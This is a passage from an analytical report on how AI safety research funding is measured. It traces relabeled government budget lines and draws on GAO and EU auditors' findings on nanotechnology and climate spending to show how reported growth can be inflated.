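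That percentage is weak evidence about governments, which don't get a tax cut for passing a threshold. The method applies to them better, but its results are less conclusive. Chen and colleagues had tax records for a large number of companies and could see what happened at the exact point where relabeling began to earn a tax cut. Someone tracing a single program has only one budget line that grew and one that shrank, and the two changes may be unrelated.

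Another part of the DARPA exhibits shows that a match between totals can misleadingly look like a merger of two projects. In 2016 DARPA spent $41.4 million on a project called Cyber Technology. In 2017 that project had no funding, while the budget for a neighboring security project rose by $45.6 million.

Plan X, a system for planning military operations in computer networks, moved from the old project to the security project, as DARPA notes, but its funding fell from $32.4 million the year before to $23.3 million. The other program in the old project, a contest for automated cyber defense, already drew part of its money from the security project and was ending. The move therefore accounts for only about half of the security project's increase, and newer programs account for much of the rest.

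A shrinking budget line is a reason to look further. In the case of Assured Autonomy, the sums alone would have been a weak basis for a conclusion, but two other kinds of evidence support them. DARPA itself described the newer program as an outgrowth of the older one, and planned work disappeared from the older program as the newer one began.

### NSF's security program

Secure and Trustworthy Cyberspace, NSF's program on computer security and privacy, is a harder case. NSF has used that title since about 2011 and called an earlier security program Trustworthy Computing. At that time, "trustworthy" referred to computer systems in general, years before governments began to budget for trustworthy AI.

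A keyword search would therefore count the program as safety funding in every year. That overstates funding in each year but adds little to the growth, because the program is in both the first and last totals. An analyst who relies on official lists of AI safety work would instead mistake the program for a new investment made between 2019 and 2024, because it is missing from the short list in the 2019 strategic plan but appears in the 2024 report.

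The documents that list the program do not give its yearly funding. In its budget supplement for fiscal 2025, the National Science and Technology Council describes the program in one line and gives no dollar amount for it or for the programs listed near it. The Council's *NITRD Supplement to the President's FY2021 Budget* (2020) has budget tables for 2019 to 2021, but they divide the money by agency and category, so the closest figure is NSF's total spending on cybersecurity and privacy.

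That figure would be a poor substitute because growth in the category could come entirely from NSF's other security programs, such as the one that protects the computer networks scientists use. The analyst would need the program's total from NSF's own budget justifications, and even that total would not separate grants on AI from grants on other topics, such as encryption or passwords.

The program therefore can't be classed as "new" when assessing the claim that it was part of a response to the 2023 plan. The AI projects that got it included in the 2024 report might be a real change of direction, in which case part of the program was refocused. They might equally be work that NSF would have funded anyway as its researchers became interested in AI. The verdict for the program as a whole is "undetermined", and an analyst could improve on it only by reading the grants, as auditors have done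 in other fields.

### Safe Learning-Enabled Systems

Testing the procedure on a program that seems to have been new helps show whether it finds relabeling where there was none. NSF published the call for *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* on February 27, 2023. Of the programs in the 2024 report, this one came closest to the alignment problem. The call's document history lists no earlier call that it replaced.

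The absence of such a note is good evidence that NSF had not run the program before under another name, but weaker evidence that it had never funded the work. Researchers with ideas for making learning systems safer could already have applied to other NSF programs, and some of this program's grantees may have done so. Their earlier grants would show how much of the research was new to them.

The published figures are single announcements rather than a yearly budget:

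| Item | Amount | Years covered |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier program of the same name | None found | – |
| Private grant to NSF for the program | $5 million | Not stated |
| Awards announced by NSF | $10.9 million | Not stated |

ExecutiveGov, a news site about the US government, reports that the $10.9 million went to 11 projects, or about $1 million each. NSF presented the sum as its own investment, though it named its two philanthropic partners. One of them, Open Philanthropy, recommended a $5 million grant to NSF, which would pass it on to the researchers.

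If NSF spent all of the private grant on those 11 projects, the public paid $5.9 million, or 54% of the announced total. The public share may have been higher, because the call had a second deadline in January 2024 and NSF could have kept some of the private money for later awards. Either way, a table of government safety funding should include a note if it lists the full $10.9 million.

Step 7 doesn't help here. Three divisions of NSF's computing directorate ran the program together, and a few million dollars would be hard to notice in their combined budgets. NSF may have received extra money for the program or funded slightly fewer grants on other subjects.

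The verdict is "new" for the activity and "undetermined" for whether the public money was additional. That is still a better result for NSF than the other traces gave, because the call made safety central to the research and NSF funded specific projects under it. But the program was not a response to the 2023 strategic plan, which the White House published about three months after the call.

NSF has since archived the program page, which means only that the agency is no longer taking applications under this call. Researchers may go on spending their grants for years. To find out whether NSF has stopped funding the subject, an analyst would have to look for a later call with similar requirements.

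### Where the procedure fails

Small programs are the most common problem. An agency may not publish a separate figure for a program that costs a few million dollars a year, and much of the research closest to AI safety is on that scale. The analyst can add up individual grants instead, but has to spread each one over the years it covers.

Splits, mergers and moves cause mistakes even where the figures are good. DARPA's HIVE program, which designed chips for analyzing large sets of data, had $18.0 million in 2018 and nothing in the same exhibit for 2019, because DARPA had moved it to a different part of the budget. A sentence at the end of the program's description explains the move. DARPA had already renamed the program once, from Portable Analytics to HIVE. It marks name changes with an asterisk and the word "formerly", but the note can disappear after a year or two. The HIVE note is in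 the 2017 edition and gone by 2019.

Successors are harder to identify than predecessors, because an agency that starts a program has little reason to mention the one that just finished. In a later call, DARPA asked for AI that combines logical reasoning with machine learning, to make systems that are "robust, assured, and, therefore, trustworthy". This could be a successor to Assured Autonomy, but the shared word "assured" is not enough to show that it is. Before joining the two budget lines, the analyst would want a statement from DARPA connecting them, some of the same research teams, or a transfer of money.

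Budgets can also arrive too late to check a claim while people are still discussing it. The Pentagon announced its overall request for fiscal 2023 in March 2022, and DARPA's detailed plan followed nearly a month later, on April 25. C4ISRNET's *DARPA budget request seeks to bolster critical defense technologies* (2022) then reported that DARPA wanted $412 million for AI. Before April 25, outsiders had no breakdown to search for older programs. Actual spending figures take much longer and usually appear in the budget two years later.

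Some differences between a budget request and the actual figure are only bookkeeping. In 2018, a transfer to small-business research left DARPA's group of computing programs with $13.2 million less than planned, which an analyst could easily mistake for a cut.

Classified work sets a firmer limit on tracing. DARPA's *Network-Centric Warfare Technology* (2019) attributes a requested increase for 2020 to three named programs and to "classified program expansion", but gives no sum for the classified part. Safety research on military AI could be growing or shrinking inside such lines, and even a careful reading of public documents would not reveal it.

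The procedure is weakest when a program changes its content but keeps its name, because an analyst has no reason to open the grants. In 2019 DARPA requested $24.1 million to start a program called Accelerating Artificial Intelligence. It covered ways to approve military software automatically, technology to restore movement to people with damaged nervous systems, and methods for assessing "trustworthiness", which seems to have meant the trustworthiness of people, since the plans mention interviews and vetting. DARPA could have moved the whole budget from medicine to software approval, which has some bearing on AI safety, without changing the program's title or total.

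## What auditors found when they checked labeled research

Reading grants one by one is slow, and nobody seems to have done it for AI safety funding as a whole. Auditors have done it for nanotechnology, and they have also examined the totals that governments report for climate spending. The error rates they found don't transfer directly to AI, but most of the same mistakes are possible in AI budgets.

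### Reading the projects

In fiscal 2006, US agencies spent about $1.3 billion on nanotechnology research. They reported $37.7 million of this, or 3%, as research on the technology's risks to health, safety and the environment. The official definition covered only work "whose primary purpose" was to understand and address those risks. This primary-purpose test gave auditors a definite criterion for checking whether projects were labeled correctly.

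For GAO's *Nanotechnology* (2008), auditors collected details of 119 projects from the five agencies that accounted for 96% of the reported money. They judged each project's purpose from abstracts and grant applications, then discussed doubtful cases with the agencies and changed their judgment where an agency could support its own. Agencies had reason to defend their projects at that stage, so the final count of errors is more likely too low than too high.

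The auditors concluded that 22 projects, worth about $7 million, were not mainly about risk. In GAO's *Nanotechnology* (2012), they reviewed 236 projects from fiscal 2010 and found 43 whose main purpose was unclear.

| Agency | 2006: not mainly about risk | 2010: unclear |
|---|---|---|
| National Science Foundation (NSF) | 20 of 66 | 20 of 49 |
| National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH) | 2 of 23 | 2 of 49 |
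| National Institutes of Health (NIH) | 0 of 18 | 3 of 58 |
| Environmental Protection Agency | 0 of 10 | 3 of 32 |
| NIST | 0 of 2 | 6 of 11 |
| Food and Drug Administration (FDA) | None reported | 9 of 29 |
| Consumer Product Safety Commission | None reported | 0 of 8 |
| All projects | 22 of 119 | 43 of 236 |
| Money | $6.5 million of $37.0 million | $15.5 million of $91.4 million |

Both counts come to 18% of the projects, but the first covers projects the auditors decided did not belong, and the second covers projects they couldn't decide about. Some of the 43 may have belonged, so the matching percentages are not evidence that the error rate stayed the same.

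The errors were concentrated at NSF, which accounted for 20 of the 22 misplaced projects in 2006. The other four agencies got only 2 of 53 wrong. NSF funds basic science, which often serves several purposes at once, while an agency that exists to protect workers can easily identify projects about risk. Since NSF also runs many of the AI programs that officials describe as trustworthy, its error rate of about 30% is a more relevant warning for AI than the average across all five agencies. However, that rate comes from another field and a single year.

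### Using AI for security and securing AI

Many of the 22 projects used nanotechnology to solve other problems. Several NSF grants paid for better filters for water or gases, and others for ways to clean up contaminated soil. NIOSH had included work on sensors that detect toxic gases in the workplace. This work could make people safer, but it would not show whether nanoparticles harm people who breathe them in.

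AI research divides in the same way.

| Technology | Research on its own risks | Research that uses it against other risks |
|---|---|---|
| Nanotechnology | How the size of inhaled particles affects their toxicity | Sensors for toxic gases |
| AI | Finding hidden behavior in AI models (TrojAI) | Using AI to counter attacks on computer networks (the ACTION institute) |

One way to sort projects is by what they would make safer if they succeeded. TrojAI would make AI models safer, while ACTION would make computer networks safer but may leave the AI that defends them no more secure than before. Auditors who applied the nanotechnology rule strictly would probably group both ACTION and Semantic Forensics, the program that detects altered video, with the water filters, though they might still count as safety funding any of ACTION's budget that goes to protecting its own AI tools.

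The comparison works less well for projects that serve both aims. In its second review, GAO couldn't tell how much of some research on nanotechnology-based drugs concerned safety and how much concerned whether the drugs worked. The health department pointed out that the law requires regulators to evaluate the two in relation to each other. AI has many cases like this. For example, a method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably makes it both safer and a better product. Such cases were a minority in nanotechnology, but they could be a large part of the AI research closest to safety, so a primary-purpose test would probably leave auditors with more projects they couldn't classify.

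The nanotechnology auditors also had a definition, a total and a list of projects. US budget documents contain none of these for AI safety. The nearest thing to a list, the 20 entries under Strategy 4 in the 2024 progress report, has no dollar amounts. Auditors would have to ask agencies to identify the grants behind each entry before they could calculate an error rate.

### A climate total that kept changing

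Checking a single year's projects can't show whether officials have changed what they count over time. GAO's *Climate Change* (2005) examined this problem in reports by the White House budget office, which showed federal climate funding rising from $2.35 billion in 1993 to $5.09 billion in 2004, a 55% increase after inflation. The auditors concluded that it was unclear whether funding had grown that much, because the budget office kept changing what it counted without explaining the changes.

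The largest jump came in 2003, when reported funding for climate technology rose by $918 million. About 47% of that came from accounts that the budget office had not listed before. The other $488 million came from two existing Energy Department accounts, one for nuclear energy and one that included research on fusion and hydrogen, with no net change across the remaining accounts.

Officials told GAO that they had widened some definitions to include more nuclear programs because the Bush administration, unlike the Clinton administration, considered nuclear power part of its climate work. The auditors could not determine how much of the two accounts' growth was new money and how much came from counting old programs.

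The agencies counted in the total also changed. The Defense Department first appeared in 2003, with $83 million. A US program against the drug trade in the Andes appeared that year with $2 million, on the grounds that reducing illegal coca growing in Peru helps store carbon. That may be true, but few people who read that climate funding had risen would have guessed that the total included drug enforcement.

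In 2002 the budget office also stopped making a useful distinction. Until then, it had separated programs mainly about climate from those that merely helped, such as grants to insulate low-income homes. In 2001 it reported $619 million of energy conservation funding in the first group and $191 million in the second. Federal AI budgets make a similar distinction between Core AI and the AI Crosscut, but not for safety research.

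Officials had reasonable excuses. Congress wanted the recent reports within 45 days of the president's budget request, so the budget office relied on whatever figures agencies could produce quickly. Nobody had required the office to keep the same format from one report to the next or to explain changes. It had also kept the figures consistent across the three years each report covered.

Each federal computing supplement also covers several years, so anyone studying AI budgets can compare years within one edition. This is safer than taking the first figure from an old edition and the last from a new one.

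### Programs with several purposes

GAO's *Climate Change* (2018) applied a primary-purpose test to whole programs. The auditors read the budget justifications of six agencies, which accounted for $11.4 billion of the $13.2 billion in climate funding proposed for 2017. They used a list of climate terms to examine how the agencies described 533 programs. Only 18 had climate change as their main purpose, and these would receive $632 million, or about 6% of the six agencies' total.

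GAO publicized the other part of this result, that 94% of the six agencies' reported climate funding went to programs that were not dedicated to climate change. The climate reports openly included programs with other aims, so the 94% is not an error rate. The nanotechnology definition, by contrast, required risk to be a project's primary purpose, so a water filter on that list was an error. Of the 515 climate programs that failed the test, 331 were for clean energy. Agencies also wanted those programs to cut energy costs and reduce dependence on foreign fuel, but a better solar panel reduces emissions whatever reason the agency gave for funding it.

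The auditors classified whole programs, so one that funded a hundred projects on climate and a hundred on other subjects would not have counted as a climate program. By this test, NSF had no climate programs. Even the 18 programs that did count were open to dispute, since officials who coordinate federal climate research said these programs served their agencies' own missions and did not have climate change as a primary purpose. The six agencies were also not a representative sample.

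The EU avoids this all-or-nothing choice by counting part of a program. Its executive, the European Commission, counts 100%, 40% or none of the spending as climate spending, depending on how much it expects the spending to contribute to climate goals. It adapted this method from the OECD's tags for development aid. Using this method, the Commission reported €216 billion of climate spending for 2014–2020, or 20.1% of the budget, just above the 20% target.

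For *Climate spending in the 2014-2020 EU budget* (2022), the European Court of Auditors kept the three weights but reassigned them using scientific studies and its earlier audits. It estimated that the Commission had overstated climate spending by at least €72 billion and that the true share of the budget was around 13%. More than 80% of the excess was in farming. For example, the Commission had counted as climate spending 40% of the money spent on a group of rural programs that included village renewal. Of 17 village projects in the auditors' samples, ten were for local roads and only two had a link to climate.

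The auditors call these figures indicative because choosing a weight is partly a matter of judgment. But they had some firm evidence of inconsistency, since the Commission counted railway projects in full when one fund financed them and counted similar projects at 40% when two other funds did.

Research was a small part of this audit. The European Court of Auditors examined 24 projects from Horizon 2020, the EU's research program at the time, and found that nine had a weaker link to climate than the Commission had claimed. The Commission had overstated climate funding for those nine by about €0.3 billion, or 1% of the program's reported climate funding. The auditors did not check the thousands of other projects, so the 1% is not an error rate for the whole program.

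The choice of counting rule can matter more than any error in applying it. Suppose a quarter of the $40 million for Secure Code, the hypothetical software program, goes to grants mainly about the security of AI models.

| Rule | Who used it | Amount counted as AI safety |
|---|---|---|
| The whole program, if that is its main purpose | GAO, for climate in 2018 | $0 |
| Each grant, if that is its main purpose | GAO, for nanotechnology in 2008 | $10 million |
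| 40% of a program that makes a moderate contribution | European Commission | $16 million |
| Anything with some relevance | NSF, for nanotechnology in 2010 | $40 million |

An honest official could report any of these four amounts. Counting grant by grant is the most informative rule for research programs that cover several subjects, but it takes the most work.

### Why officials chose the wrong heading

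The nanotechnology auditors traced most of the errors in 2006 to a change of categories. From 2001 to 2004, agencies had sorted their research under nine headings, including "nanoscale processes for environmental improvement", which suited a filter project. In fiscal 2005, officials replaced these with seven new headings, none of which covered such work, although many of the projects were still running. Program managers told GAO that they had used the risk category because no other category fit better.

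AI programs could have the same problem. In the fiscal 2026 budget supplement, officials dropped ethics from the description of federal AI research. A program manager with an unfinished grant on the ethics of AI might report it under "security and resilience" because no other category fits better, and the grant would then look like new security research.

The missing category is a weaker explanation for 2010, because many of the grants from before 2005 had presumably ended. NSF officials instead said that they had included any project with some relevance to risk. NIOSH and the FDA had counted all the nanotechnology research they reported, arguing that they exist to protect health and safety. A national AI safety institute could use the same argument to count everything it does, including work that mainly helps companies adopt AI.

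The budget office also told agencies not to report the same dollar twice, but gave them no rule for splitting a project between categories. For the 2010 figures, NSF and NIST reported only the relevant part of a mixed project, while NIH put the whole of a single project in one category. Two agencies could therefore fund identical grants and report different amounts. The budget office's analysts might have noticed this if they had looked at individual projects, but for the 2006 figures they reviewed only agency totals.

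Some errors concerned whose money was counted and whether it had been spent, rather than the subject of the research. For one EU fund, the Commission included in its climate figures €1.5 billion that national governments had paid. Similarly, NSF announced awards for Safe Learning-Enabled Systems that were partly funded by philanthropic donors. The Commission also based most of its climate figures on planned or committed money, some of which governments might never spend.

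### The research that totals left out

The first nanotechnology review also found safety research that was missing from the total. Between 2004 and 2007 the FDA ran 15 projects on possible health risks, including one on whether tiny particles in sunscreen pass through the skin. The FDA paid for them from its operating funds because it had no research budget, so the total included none of them. NIH's work on using nanoparticles to deliver drugs also produced information on how toxic the particles were and whether they built up in the body. NIH correctly left this work out of the total because its main purpose was medical.

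NIST told the auditors that it did much more research useful for studying risks than it reported as risk research. Scientists need a reliable way to measure a particle before they can assess how dangerous it is, but NIST reported most of its measurement work under instruments and standards. GAO did not estimate the value of the research left out of the $37.7 million total, so its finding that $7 million did not belong there does not show that the total was too high.

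The published total for 2010 also left out $8 million from the 2009 economic stimulus law that NIH had spent on risk research. That was about half the total for all the projects whose purpose was unclear. The computerized keyword search NIH used to find its projects also missed one small subproject because its abstract contained none of the keywords.

Safety funding totals can also omit AI safety research for the same reasons. A study of how language models produce their answers might be valuable to safety researchers, but an agency could easily report it as basic AI research. If a regulator tests AI medical devices using its operating budget, that spending might not appear in a research total at all. A review that removed misplaced projects without looking for missing ones would make safety funding look smaller than it is.

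Some work is hard to count under any rule. Budget office staff gave GAO the example of an agency that makes a planned sea wall higher because of rising seas. The extra height is a response to climate change, but the agency may never record its cost separately. Likewise, when a team spends a few extra weeks testing a government AI system before using it, the cost of that testing may never be recorded separately.

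### What auditors asked for and what became of it

A written definition that settles the hard cases is the most direct remedy for misplaced projects. In 2008 GAO asked the White House science office to give agencies better guidance on reporting risk research. John Marburger, the office's director, generally accepted the findings but replied that agencies already had more guidance on this than on perhaps any other area of federal research. He said the totals were open to "reasonable, different interpretations" and that more detail would not improve coordination.

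Marburger had a point, since the auditors had found that agencies coordinated their risk research well. But Congress had asked for the review partly because of concerns about how the government funded this research, and people with those concerns needed an accurate total.

The science office never issued new guidance, and GAO closed the recommendation as "not implemented". If anything, agencies ended up with less clarity. While preparing a research strategy for 2011, the budget office asked them for a second count of risk research and explicitly did not limit it to projects whose primary purpose was studying risk. The 2012 review led to two more recommendations, for performance measures and for estimates of what the necessary research would cost, and GAO closed both as "not implemented" too.

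When a definition changes, officials can restate past figures to match the new one. A bridge table, which GAO calls a crosswalk, sets the old and new versions side by side. The budget office published a partial crosswalk in May 2004 that showed 2003 climate funding under the earlier method. But the table did not identify which of the added amounts came from new programs, which from existing programs that officials had started to count, and which from other categories, and a reader needs that breakdown to detect relabeling.

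In 2005 GAO recommended that officials keep the same format from year to year, explain any changes and maintain a full bridge table. The budget office agreed. Stephenson (2006), a GAO director, reported partial progress in testimony to Congress titled *Climate Change*. The budget office had begun to state which kind of budget figure each table contained and had added existing tax breaks. The federal climate science program had started to explain changes in its own reports. Stephenson did not mention a bridge table among the improvements.

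According to GAO, the budget office sent Congress no climate funding report between April 2018 and January 27, 2026.

The European Commission restated past years in a way that raised its totals. It applied weights from the 2021–2027 budget to earlier transport and energy projects, which increased one fund's climate contribution for 2014–2020 from €11 billion to €21 billion. Auditors had earlier asked it to correct overestimates in rural development, but it replied that the method needed to stay stable until the end of the budget period. The law partly excuses this inconsistency, because it fixed the weights for rural development but not for the transport and energy fund. Still, restating past figures only when the result is flattering makes them less trustworthy.

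In 2022 the European Court of Auditors recommended common guidelines for all climate spending by June 2025, and scientific evidence for the farming figures by June 2026. The Commission had already adjusted some weights for the new budget period to match programs' real contributions more closely, though the auditors thought other changes created new problems.

A definition of AI safety could be fairly short. It could count a grant only if the main aim is to make AI systems themselves safer or more secure, and tell agencies how to divide grants with several aims. It should also include a separate category for using AI against other dangers, such as network attacks and faked video. Otherwise, program managers with such projects will face the same choice as those with water filters did in 2005, and many will probably classify the projects as safety.

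## How relabeling changes claimed growth

Listing a water filter as risk research inflates that year's total, but it inflates claimed growth only if the filter wasn't listed the year before. Officials and their critics argue mostly about growth, so when a project was labeled can matter more to them than whether the label fits.

### Where an increase comes from

Anyone who has the figures for each program can split the change in a labeled total into five parts:

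Change in the labeled total = growth in lines labeled in both years + the earlier year's cost of newly labeled lines + growth in those lines + new lines − lines that ended or lost the label

Suppose a government reports that its AI safety funding rose from $40 million to $100 million in one year. Behind that total are these lines:

| Lines | Cost in year 1 | Counted in year 1 | Cost in year 2 | Real change |
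|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labeled in both years | $40 million | $40 million | $45 million | +$5 million |
| Newly labeled | $38 million | $0 | $40 million | +$2 million |
| New | $0 | $0 | $15 million | +$15 million |
| All | $78 million | $40 million | $100 million | +$22 million |

Reported growth is $60 million, or 150%. The government was already spending $38 million of that, so only $22 million is new. At constant coverage (counting the same programs in both years), funding rose from $78 million to $100 million, or 28%.

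The 28% figure is correct only if the newly labeled lines are safety research. If they are more like the water filters, an analyst should remove them from both years, which leaves growth from $40 million to $60 million, or 50%. The more skeptical reading gives the higher growth rate because it shrinks the starting total. The increase in dollars hardly changes ($20 million instead of $22 million), so it is worth quoting next to any percentage.

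No program in the example ended or lost its label. When a program loses its label but continues, as the renamed American and British institutes did, an analyst who wants constant coverage has to add its funding back, just as they add the $38 million to year 1.

### When mislabeling cancels out

Mislabeling that stays in proportion does not affect the growth rate. Let *m* be the share of labeled money that doesn't belong under the heading. Then:

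Genuine year 2 ÷ genuine year 1 = (reported year 2 ÷ reported year 1) × (1 − *m* in year 2) ÷ (1 − *m* in year 1)

If 40% of the money was mislabeled in both years of the example, genuine funding rose from $24 million to $60 million. The government overstated the level by two-thirds each year, but the 150% growth it reported is correct. If the mislabeled share rose from zero to 40%, the formula gives the 50% growth calculated above. If the share fell from 40% to zero, genuine funding rose from $24 million to $100 million, or 317%, so the reported growth was far too low.

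The nanotechnology audits provide a rough test of how much mislabeling changes measured growth. GAO rejected or questioned about 18% of the audited projects in both fiscal 2006 and fiscal 2010. Those projects received 17.6% of the audited funding in 2006 and 17.0% in 2010. Funding for all the audited projects rose 147%, from $37.0 million to $91.4 million. Without the disputed projects, it rose 149%, from $30.5 million to $75.9 million.

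The share is nearly constant, but this is partly luck, because the 2010 share consists of projects whose purpose was unclear. If all of those projects did belong, genuine funding tripled, and the mislabeling in 2006 hid some of the growth. Differences in coverage had the opposite effect and exaggerated the growth. The 2006 total left out the FDA's risk research, but the 2010 review included 29 FDA projects. Some of the apparent growth is therefore research that officials had not counted before, which the error rates alone would not show.

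### The federal AI totals

The US government publishes a yearly total for all AI research but not for AI safety research. In 2024, officials presented the overall total as evidence of their commitment to safe AI. NITRD's examples of what agencies should report as Core AI include machine vision, machine learning, language processing, chips designed for neural networks, and security problems specific to AI, such as flaws in a system's goals. Only the last is plainly safety research, and it has no separate total. The latest official figures show AI research growing by 7% from 2024 to 2025. If safety's share fell from 5% to 4% over the same period, safety research would have shrunk by 14%.

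The series shows how much coverage matters, because officials have changed it several times. They first collected the figures for fiscal 2020, after an executive order required agencies to count AI research in a standard way. Federal Budget IQ (2019) put that year's request at $973.5 million and noted that it left out defense agencies. The fiscal 2025 request was $3,316.1 million, an apparent rise of 241%. But $676.1 million of the 2025 request was for the Defense Department, including DARPA. Without that money, the rise is 171%. NITRD still describes the series as "nondefense", which is wrong for the later years.

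The growth chart in the National Science and Technology Council's 2024 progress report begins in fiscal 2018, with no figure for the AI Crosscut. By 2024 the Crosscut was $1,188.5 million, or 40% of the total. Adding it would make the total two-thirds larger even if Core AI had stayed at its 2024 level throughout. According to NITRD's list of changes, officials did not create the AI reporting category until fiscal 2020, when they also narrowed an overlapping category on human-computer interaction. They revised the definitions of most categories again for fiscal 2023.

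The National AI Research Institutes first appeared in the fiscal 2022 report. They are a small part of the total, so even if earlier totals left them out completely, the resulting break would be much smaller than the one caused by the missing Crosscut.

### One request, several growth rates

The fiscal 2025 request can look like a small or large increase even when coverage stays the same. In the table below, supplemental funds are money Congress grants outside the regular yearly appropriations.

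| Baseline for the 2025 request of $3,316.1 million | Amount | Change |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 request | $3,085.8 million | +7.5% |
| 2024 enacted | $2,977.5 million | +11.4% |
| 2023 actual | $3,121.9 million | +6.2% |
| 2023 actual, with supplemental funds | $3,206.6 million | +3.4% |

In its supplement for fiscal 2025, the National Science and Technology Council reported an increase of 6.5% over the 2024 request. It seems to have calculated this from rounded amounts, $3.3 billion and $3.1 billion. The increase is 7.5% when calculated from the exact amount that NITRD published for the 2024 request. The comparisons with 2023 span two years, so a rise of 6.2% is only about 3% a year, before inflation.

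Officials switched baselines within a paragraph when they discussed the AI institutes. They described the institutes' request of $72.3 million as a 4.8% increase but did not name the earlier amount, which was the 2024 enacted sum.

| Fiscal year | Request | Enacted | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | – | – | $77.9 million |
| 2023 | – | $91.9 million | $118.5 million |
| 2024 | $110.1 million | $69.0 million | – |
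| 2025 | $72.3 million | – | – |

The institutes' funding was down 34% from one request to the next, the comparison used for the AI total, and down 39% from actual spending in 2023. Although the switch between comparisons looks bad, officials may just have used whichever was easiest to make from each table. For AI research as a whole, they passed over the more flattering figure of 11%.

The fall from 2023 also exaggerates the decline of the institutes. The Agriculture Department's installments alone fell from $40 million in 2023 to $8 million in 2024. Nobody can extend the table to 2026 from the same source, because the new supplement replaces the institutes' figures with a link to NSF's website.

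### How $934 million appeared in a finished year

In May 2026 the National Science and Technology Council put AI research for fiscal 2024 at $3,911.3 million, 31% more than the $2,977.5 million it had published eighteen months earlier. Comparing the two sets of figures agency by agency shows where the difference lies.

| Agency | 2024 enacted, published November 2024 | 2024 actual, published May 2026 | Difference |
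|---|---|---|---|
| Energy Department, except nuclear weapons agency | $183.3 million | $407.5 million | +$224.2 million |
| NSF | $602.6 million | $824.9 million | +$222.3 million |
| National Institutes of Health (NIH) | $1,060.2 million | $1,270.1 million | +$209.9 million |
| Defense Department, except DARPA | $367.9 million | $483.3 million | +$115.4 million |
| All others | $763.5 million | $925.5 million | +$162.0 million |
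| Total | $2,977.5 million | $3,911.3 million | +$933.8 million |

Part of the gap is ordinary, because actual figures usually differ from enacted ones and the new total includes supplemental funds that the old one listed separately. But supplemental funding for all federal computing research in 2024 was only $223.6 million, which can account for at most a quarter of the gap. In 2023, the actual figure was just 6% above the enacted one.

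The test that Mitchell and colleagues used on climate finance also works here. Between the two editions, the 2024 total for all federal computing research rose by $808.7 million. The total for AI research, which is part of that figure, rose by $125.1 million more than that. At least $125.1 million of the AI increase must therefore be money that was already in the computing total and that agencies either moved to AI or started to count as AI.

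Most of NIH's AI research is in the Crosscut, and the largest piece belongs to a category for managing and analyzing large data sets. In the November 2024 edition, NIH counted 30.5% of its spending in that category as AI in each of the three years shown. In the May 2026 edition, it counted 40.3% in all three years. The actual AI share would normally vary from year to year, so NIH probably multiplies the category's total by a fixed percentage and chose a higher one for the new edition. The change added about $130 million to the 2024 figure.

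NIH may well have been right to raise the percentage, since biomedical researchers have taken up AI quickly and 30.5% may have been too low. Because the percentage is constant within each edition, raising it changes the level but not the growth rate within that edition. In the later edition, AI research grew by 7%, from $3,911.3 million in 2024 to an estimated $4,191.3 million in 2025. An analyst who took 2024 from the older edition and 2025 from the newer one would instead report growth of 41%.

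The Energy Department's increase seems to have a different cause. In the older edition, four of its offices reported AI research, not counting the nuclear weapons agency, while the newer edition names seven. Officials published no table reconciling the two editions, so outsiders can't tell how much of the department's extra $224 million comes from the added offices.

The same problem affects the proposed cut for 2026. The administration requested $2,822.8 million, 33% below the 2025 estimate. Officials attributed the reductions across federal computing research partly to efficiency and partly to agencies' tendency to spend more on high-priority research than they request. The second explanation has some support, since the 2025 estimate was 26% above the 2025 request. Comparing the 2026 request with the 2025 request removes this effect and gives a fall of 15%. However, the 2026 request uses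 NIH's higher percentage and the 2025 request used the lower one, so at constant coverage the proposed cut was probably deeper than 15%. Congress rejected most of the cuts proposed for science agencies.

### When the capability side is relabeled too

Many people care less about the safety total than about how it compares with spending on capability research, which aims to make AI more powerful. That ratio depends on how both kinds of research are labeled. Suppose the same invented government spent $800 million on capability research in year 1 and $1,000 million in year 2, but listed only $400 million of the year 1 spending under an AI heading.

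| Which labels changed | Safety as a share of capability, year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Neither (constant coverage) | 9.8% | 10% |
| Safety only | 5% | 10% |
| Capability only | 19.5% | 10% |
| Both | 10% | 10% |

Safety research in this example grew slightly faster than capability research. If officials relabel only safety programs, safety research seems to have doubled its share. If they relabel only capability programs, it seems to have lost half its share. When they relabel both at a similar rate, the errors nearly cancel and the ratio is about right, even though both growth rates are badly wrong. This cancellation is unreliable because ministers and agencies adopt fashionable labels when it suits them, and the safety and capability labels may not be fashionable at the same time.

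Names on the capability side do change. The interagency group that wrote the 2024 progress report was called the Artificial Intelligence R&D working group. NITRD now calls it the Super Intelligence R&D working group, says it was "formed in 2018 to coordinate Federal SI R&D", and describes the spending dashboard as covering "SI R&D". The spending is the old AI total, but someone who saw the new name first might conclude that the United States has put billions of dollars into a superintelligence program since 2018.

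### The Genesis Mission

The largest recent announcement that could distort the ratio concerns the Genesis Mission, a program to speed up scientific research with AI. President Trump launched it by executive order in November 2025. The order, as quoted by Lockwood, made its joint funding competitions "subject to available appropriations", so it provided no money by itself. On July 22, 2026, officials announced "more than $5 billion in Federal commitments" in the White House's *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission* (2026).

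*White House commits $5B to AI-driven Genesis Mission*, a summary by the consultancy Strategic Partnerships, reported "more than $5 billion in new funding". The statements it summarized did not describe the money as new. They listed the agencies' contributions as research awards, funding opportunities, datasets and research facilities, and gave no breakdown. In *Unleashing the Golden Age of Science*, his testimony to Congress, the president's science adviser likewise refers to "total commitments" (Kratsios, 2026).

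Two newsletters published most of the missing detail: *3-Minute Read* (2026) from UIDP, a group that connects universities with industry, and *The Week of July 27, 2026* (2026) from the American Institute of Physics (AIP).

| Agency | Amount | Where the money was in July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Energy Department | Over $250 million | In the department's budget |
| Defense Department | Over $200 million | In its 2026 budget |
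| Defense Department | Over $1.3 billion | Planned for 2027 |
| NIH | Over $1.2 billion | Partly obligated in 2026, partly planned for 2027 |
| NSF | Up to $583 million | Not stated |
| NASA | Over $100 million | "Over the next few years" |
| Not accounted for | About $1.4 billion | Not stated |

At least $450 million of the $5 billion, from Energy and Defense, was therefore existing money, as was whatever NIH had already obligated. At least $1.3 billion was money that Congress had not yet granted. The existing share could therefore be anywhere from about 9% to about 74%.

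According to UIDP, Congress had appropriated nothing specifically for Genesis beyond an original $300 million, 6% of the announced total. Agencies had to find the rest in their general budgets or hope to get it later. Kratsios told a House committee that the money would come from NSF, NASA and other agencies, and that overall federal research funding was set to decline in 2027, according to Scientific American's *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research* (2026).

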